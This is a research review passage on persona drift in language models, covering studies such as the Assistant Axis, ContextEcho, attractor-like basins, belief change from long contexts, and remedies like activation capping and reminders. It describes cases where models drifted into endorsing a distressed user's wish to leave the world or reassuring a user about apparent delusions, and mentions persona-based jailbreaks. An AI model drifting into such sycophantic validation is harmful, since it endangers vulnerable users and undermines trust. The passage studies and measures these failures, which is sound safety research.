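Chains of this kind can predict averages reasonably well. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted them to models' changing answers to mathematics questions. The predicted accuracy at turn 10 was within 0.4 percentage points of the actual figure for GPT-4.1-nano and within 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues had pairs of models with opposing views argue for ten rounds. A two-state chain predicted the share of pairs in agreement with an average error of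 about 7 percentage points, compared with 12 when the share was assumed to be constant. An error of that size is tolerable for predicting agreement but far too large for estimating a switching risk of 1 in 10,000.

None of these studies estimates a or b for a harmful persona in ordinary use. The onset rate will take many samples to measure because switches are rare. Recovery is easier to measure, since a tester can insert a harmful reply and count how many good ones follow. At a recovery rate of 1 in 10 per reply, 88% of runs would recover within 20 replies, and at 1 in 100 only 18% would, so a hundred runs would be more than enough to distinguish the two rates. The inserted reply would have to come from another rollout of the same model, because models can often detect when someone else has written part of their answer.

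## Persona drift measured in current assistants, and what reverses it

Studies of persona drift resemble ordinary use more closely than the experiments on false answers and refusals do. They measure how far a model moves, in any direction, from its trained or assigned persona during a conversation. In some studies the model ends up giving harmful replies, while in others only its manner of speaking changes, or it drops an assigned role and reverts to an ordinary assistant.

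In an early study from 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues used a system prompt to give LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, a persona and had it talk to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that the model drifted significantly within eight rounds. Li's group suspected that attention to the prompt was becoming diluted. Their remedy, split-softmax, reserves a minimum share of attention for the system prompt however long the conversation gets. Losing an assigned persona this way isn't harmful in itself.

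### Drift away from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in the internal states of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its average internal state while it answered questions as each one. They also recorded its average state when it answered as the default Assistant. Subtracting the characters' average from the Assistant's gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how closely its current state resembles the default Assistant's.

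Drift was measured in conversations where another model played the user, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects and up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models tested stayed within the Assistant's usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but ended much further from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever of three other models played the user.

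A model's position depended mostly on the latest user message, whose content explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that the models describe their inner experience drew them away. If a harmful persona had taken hold permanently, the model's position would depend much less on the latest message. But earlier replies also affect what a user says next, so a conversation can still lead a model further and further from the Assistant.

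Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to harm. Lu and colleagues had models play a character for one turn and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second reply was harmful, but the correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant's end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

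Some of the drift ended in serious harm. In one conversation, Llama gradually began to describe its relationship with a distressed simulated user as special, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen assured a user that they were not losing touch with reality, though their relatives were worried. These conversations are case studies selected by Lu and colleagues, so they don't show how often such failures happen. The models went wrong by agreeing with the user more and more, which is a different failure from Nardo's hidden villain.

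### Drift in manner only

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether long programming sessions change an assistant. They collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At various points in a session, they copied the conversation, asked the assistant an unrelated question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discarded the copy so that the question never affected the session.

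In the main comparison, 23 models read parts of one session with 9,643 agent steps. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of an assistant. Ding and colleagues compared each model's score with its score after meaningless filler text of the same length. The session text lowered the score by at least 0.30 points for 17 of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed no clear change. Newer models were not consistently steadier. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 lost almost none.

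The change was mostly in tone. A model that said it had no preferences after filler might choose Python after a real session. Answers about the model's relationship with the user changed the most, while answers to "Who are you?" and similar questions changed very little. Scores on simple factual questions stayed the same for 21 of the 22 models tested. Claiming to like Python isn't harmful, but the change had a practical downside. When asked for a single command without any introduction, four Claude models broke the format 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points more often after the real session than after filler.

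The drift was already present at the earliest points measured and did not grow over the session. Ding and colleagues generally limited the context to about 30,000 characters, so later points in a session did not necessarily have more text, which makes this weaker evidence about length than it seems. But they also found no clear change from the beginning of a session to its end when they used untruncated contexts. Compaction made little difference either, as the average gap changed by −0.03 points across 169 compactions.

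The size of the drift depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge's scores for Claude Sonnet 5 fell by an average of 0.17 points, while another judge's rose by 0.12. The judges agreed more about which models drifted most. The comparison of 23 models is also limited evidence about rollouts, because the session came from a Claude model. Most of the others were reading a different model's text and may have picked up its manner.

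Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style. Conversations from different models began in much the same region and then separated as each model settled into its own region. This also happened when Ko and Geiping removed the debating roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

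These regions, which they call attractor-like basins, correspond to conversational habits. Claude 4.5 Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most often, and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, agreed forcefully. When two different models talked, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each talked to itself. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way along the line from its usual endpoint to its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%.

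None of these endpoints is a harmful persona. The same is true of a more extreme case that Ko and Geiping cite from Anthropic's tests, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages. These results support the idea that a loop can amplify a model's habits, but they don't support the selection hypothesis's prediction that goal-directed agents will take over. Twenty turns are also too few to show that a model would stay in its basin. A consistent style could also come from sound prediction, because the context increasingly shows how this particular author writes.

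### Drift back to the Assistant

When a developer assigns a model another persona, the model may drift towards its ordinary behaviour. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms in the latest part of the conversation, without seeing the persona's description.

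The simulated student's persona became less consistent as the conversations continued. Leins and colleagues suggest that training models to give agreeable, socially expected replies may pull them away from personas like this one. Such drift makes a simulated student less useful to researchers, but it isn't a move towards harmful behaviour.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a clearer case. A personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro first suspected the agent's "heartbeats", automatic messages that regularly prompted it to check for new tasks. The actual cause was that the software running the agent put the persona in the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, though it kept the conversation history.

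Fraile Navarro then varied the two causes separately. None of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the persona at every turn, but 37 of 40 failed when it did so only at the start. All ten sessions with a single heartbeat failed, and increasing the number to 15 did not raise the rate. But the agent still answered as Paul in all 20 sessions where the first turn without the prompt came after a conversation with a person that was rich in references to the persona.

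The agent reverted from an unusual persona to the well-behaved default assistant, "I'm Claude". This could still have serious consequences, because the agent sometimes treated its user's messages as part of someone else's conversation. In 9 of the 37 failures, the delivery software would have discarded the reply, so the user would have received nothing.

### Changed opinions

A model's opinions can also change while its manner stays the same. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. In one group of tasks, two models discussed moral dilemmas or safety-related requests for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate and in 72.7% after its partner tried to persuade it with information. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 24.9% and 27.2%.

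In another group of tasks, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a political subject on the web, and then answered survey questions. Nobody tried to persuade them. After reading, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Research had less effect on stated opinions, with changes of 1.7% to 10.8%.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the model's choice of tool implied an opinion. These choices changed too, though not always by the same amount as the stated opinions. In the persuasion tasks, stated opinions mostly changed in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

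It is hard to tell how much of this was a move towards harm. Geng and colleagues chose safety-related requests that one model accepted and another refused, so a changed answer could mean that a model had begun either to comply or to refuse. The overall percentages also include moral dilemmas on which thoughtful people disagree, and a model that changes its answer to one of these after reading an argument hasn't necessarily changed character.

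### What reverses drift

Ordinary requests can partly reverse persona drift. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical questions. They then asked for practical explanations, and its internal state returned to the Assistant's range. It refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. This is far from full recovery, but it suggests that a harmful role can weaken when the user stops supplying evidence for it.

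Restoring the missing system prompt worked in all ten of Fraile Navarro's sessions. In five more sessions, the agent lost its persona and regained it within the same conversation. Contradicting the agent, as its user had done in the original incident, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases.

Even then, the recovery was often superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that seemed to have recovered whom he was talking to, and only 1 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had received the persona at every turn. This complicates the proposal to measure recovery by inserting a harmful reply and counting the good replies that follow, because a model can sound normal again without having returned to its earlier persona.

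Ding and colleagues tested a reminder, about 78 tokens long, that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, along with an example of a one-line command. To find out how much of the effect came from the reminder's content, they also inserted unrelated exchanges with the same structure, such as one about unit conversions. The table gives the average scores for Claude Sonnet 5 over ten sessions.

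| Inserted text | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges with the same structure | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| Instructions given twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement that the reminder did, so some of the effect comes from any short, orderly interruption. On tests of output format, the reminder raised the share of correct outputs from 82.1% to 90.2%, about the same as an unrelated exchange, which raised it to 89.4%.

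The remaining improvement doesn't show that the model returned to the persona it had at the start. The judge gave higher scores to answers in which the model disclaimed preferences, and the reminder instructed the model to disclaim them, so a high score shows only that the model followed a recent instruction. That is still useful, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the effect did not decline over the next 20 exchanges.

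Leins and colleagues compared five ways of correcting the student persona. Repeating the full description reduced the rate of drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. Intervening only when the ratings had changed worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. The best method used a separate model to write an instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong, and it reduced the rate by 87%. But that model received the same symptom ratings that were used to measure the outcome, so part of the reduction may come from tailoring the instructions to those ratings.

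Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, acts on the network's internal state. If h is that state at some layer, v the direction of the Assistant Axis and τ the lowest position allowed, the rule is

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big)$$

Here ⟨h,v⟩ is the position along the axis, with v scaled to length one. If τ is 10 and the position is 7, the rule adds 3 units of v, which raises the position to 10. If the position is 12, the rule changes nothing.

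They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to obtain them, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. They chose the best settings on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller elsewhere. When they replayed the conversations about delusion and suicide with the cap in place, the models gave more careful answers and encouraged contact with other people.

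Capping requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it. It also limits movement away from the Assistant regardless of which persona the model is moving toward. The angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, so a strong cap might restrain both.

### Drift as correct updating

An ideal predictor would drift too if the user's messages were more likely in a conversation with a different character. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the ordinary Assistant and 1% to a character from a story about an AI that becomes conscious. The user writes that they can feel something awakening in the model, and such a message is 20 times as likely in the story as in an ordinary conversation. Under Bayes' rule, the character's probability rises from 1% to 17%. A second message that favors the story just as strongly raises it to 80%.

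This makes it hard to count most of the measured drift as evidence of imperfect prediction. In Lu and colleagues' study, the conversations that produced drift also contained evidence for another kind of speaker. The latest message may have had a strong effect because of recency bias or because it was informative. Ding and colleagues compared real sessions with filler, which contains no evidence about an assistant's manner, so even an ideal predictor might respond differently to the two. The context also changed for Geng and colleagues' models, which were given arguments, and for Paul, which no longer had its description.

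The simulated students are a better candidate for faulty inference, because their description stayed in the context and the friend had no reason to talk them out of it. Repeating the description helped, although an ideal predictor would learn little from a second copy. But people usually repeat an instruction because someone has stopped following it, so the reminder could itself be new evidence about what should come next. The student's own replies are also evidence, so if an early one shows too few symptoms, a good predictor should expect somewhat milder symptoms from then on.

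A model that ignored its context would never drift, so a lack of drift doesn't prove good inference either. Drift can also be unacceptable when the inference is correct, because developers generally want an assistant to stay honest and careful even when the user's messages resemble a story in which it wouldn't. A model that followed the evidence perfectly could fail that requirement, and a cap that prevented this failure would make the assistant safer but its predictions less accurate.

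### Whether Qwen3-32B predicts its persona

It is also uncertain whether a post-trained model still infers who is speaking. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, the model made some of the mistakes that its training documents attributed to Qwen3, mainly harmless ones. This is some evidence that the model was predicting what Qwen3 would say. If it were answering as itself, it would use everything it knew, and the documents should have made no difference.

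The documents, about 20,000 for each belief, also stated the truth. The researchers asked their questions under several system prompts, including one that called the model Qwen and one that called it Claude. Comparing the two helps show whether training simply taught the model the false claim. In one test, the documents said that Qwen wrongly denies that a certain enzyme needs lipoic acid. The trained model denied this more often as Qwen than as Claude, although under either name it could report that Qwen was wrong. Evidently it could give the right answer but sometimes gave the wrong one in character as Qwen.

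Other results fit this reading less well. The model mostly resisted the harmful beliefs, but it also failed to adopt a harmless one about haemoglobin. In another experiment, the researchers taught it facts from 2025 and that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model predicting Qwen should then claim not to know those facts, but this model declined to answer only 5% of the time when answering as Qwen, compared with 2% as Claude.

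The researchers conclude that the model shows some signs of predicting its persona but is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3. They consider this a negative result because they had thought much stronger effects were plausible. They also doubt that the positive results show prediction at all. A system prompt that calls the model Qwen may work as an instruction to act like Qwen, and the effects were generally strongest when the prompt explicitly asked for role-play. To distinguish prediction from instruction-following, they propose training the identity into the model and then testing it without a system prompt.

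Another explanation for the weak effects, suggested by a commenter, is that the model might still predict its persona while a separate learned tendency suppresses statements it recognises as false. Asking about favourite colours or activities would avoid this problem, because post-training is less likely to have targeted those answers. If the commenter is right, the Bayesian account could describe a model's tone and tastes well but fail on questions of truth or safety. That would fit the coding sessions, where expressed preferences changed much more than answers about identity or simple facts.

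The documents had no such effect when they were only in the context, and this is the result most relevant to the convergence argument. Given up to 30,000 tokens of them, the model accepted that Qwen held the false belief, so a predictor that took the documents at face value should have expressed that belief as Qwen. The researchers admit that the set-up was odd, since a user supplied many documents about the model and then asked about their subject.

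A description of a speaker is also a different kind of evidence from the speaker's own words. The many-shot jailbreak and Bigelow and colleagues' experiments put example answers in the Assistant's turns, and models responded strongly to them. The mixture formula may therefore describe fairly well how post-trained models respond to examples of behaviour, even if they don't treat every kind of evidence about a persona as the formula requires.

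### Holding the evidence fixed

To separate drift from correct updating, researchers would need to hold the evidence fixed and change something an ideal predictor would ignore. Ding and colleagues came close to this by shuffling the contents of real sessions and, separately, substituting unrelated sessions. Each time, the drift differed from the original by only about 0.02 points. An exact updater with a fixed persona would give the shuffled result. But if an unrelated session has the same effect, the model may be responding to the general character of coding sessions and not to what this particular assistant did. Without a known posterior, we also can't tell whether the drift was the right size.

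A stronger test would start with personas whose behaviour the researchers designed. They could fine-tune a model on equal numbers of dialogues by two authors, a careful one who gives a source in every reply and a careless one who gives a source in 60% of replies. Both authors use the same templates for their wording, so nothing else distinguishes them. Each reply with a source multiplies the odds in favour of the careful author by 5/3. After ten such replies, the odds are 165 to 1, and the probability that the next reply lacks a source is 0.24%.

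The researchers could then present the same ten replies in different ways:

| Context | Correct probability of no source next | What a different prediction would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ten replies with sources | 0.24% | A general error in updating |
| The same, plus 200 exchanges that both authors write identically | 0.24% | Lost or diluted evidence |
| The same text, with the ten replies moved from the end to the beginning | 0.24% | A position bias |
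| Ten equivalent replies sampled from the model | 0.24% | A special response to its own text |
| Ten replies with sources and one without | 40% | Evidence ignored or discounted |

A model that lost half the evidence, measured in log odds, would put the probability at 2.9%, twelve times the correct 0.24%. Researchers can read these probabilities directly from an open model, so they wouldn't need thousands of samples to find the difference. The last row checks for models that seem stable only because their predictions don't depend on the preceding text. A reply without a source rules out the careful author, so the prediction should change sharply.

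A network treats typed and sampled tokens alike, so authorship can matter only if it leaves traces in the text. To vary who wrote the replies, the researchers would have to compare scripted replies with sampled replies that carry the same evidence about the author. Any sampled reply that departed from the templates would have no correct posterior, since neither author could have written it. Counting such replies would separately measure how often the model's own errors take it outside its training text.

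This test would measure how a particular network updates after fine-tuning, but it wouldn't reveal the prior over personas in a released assistant. For released assistants, researchers can only check whether the same evidence produces the same predictions, and they would have to tell the model that the speaker does not change.

The design could also test whether the model's errors favour harmful personas. The researchers could repeat it with one author who is always polite and another who is rude in 40% of replies, which would leave the correct probabilities unchanged. If padding the context raised the predicted chance of rudeness more than it had raised the predicted chance of a missing source, the errors would favour harm. Padding could instead raise the chance of rudeness less if post-training makes the model resist rudeness as strongly as Qwen3-32B resisted dangerous false beliefs.
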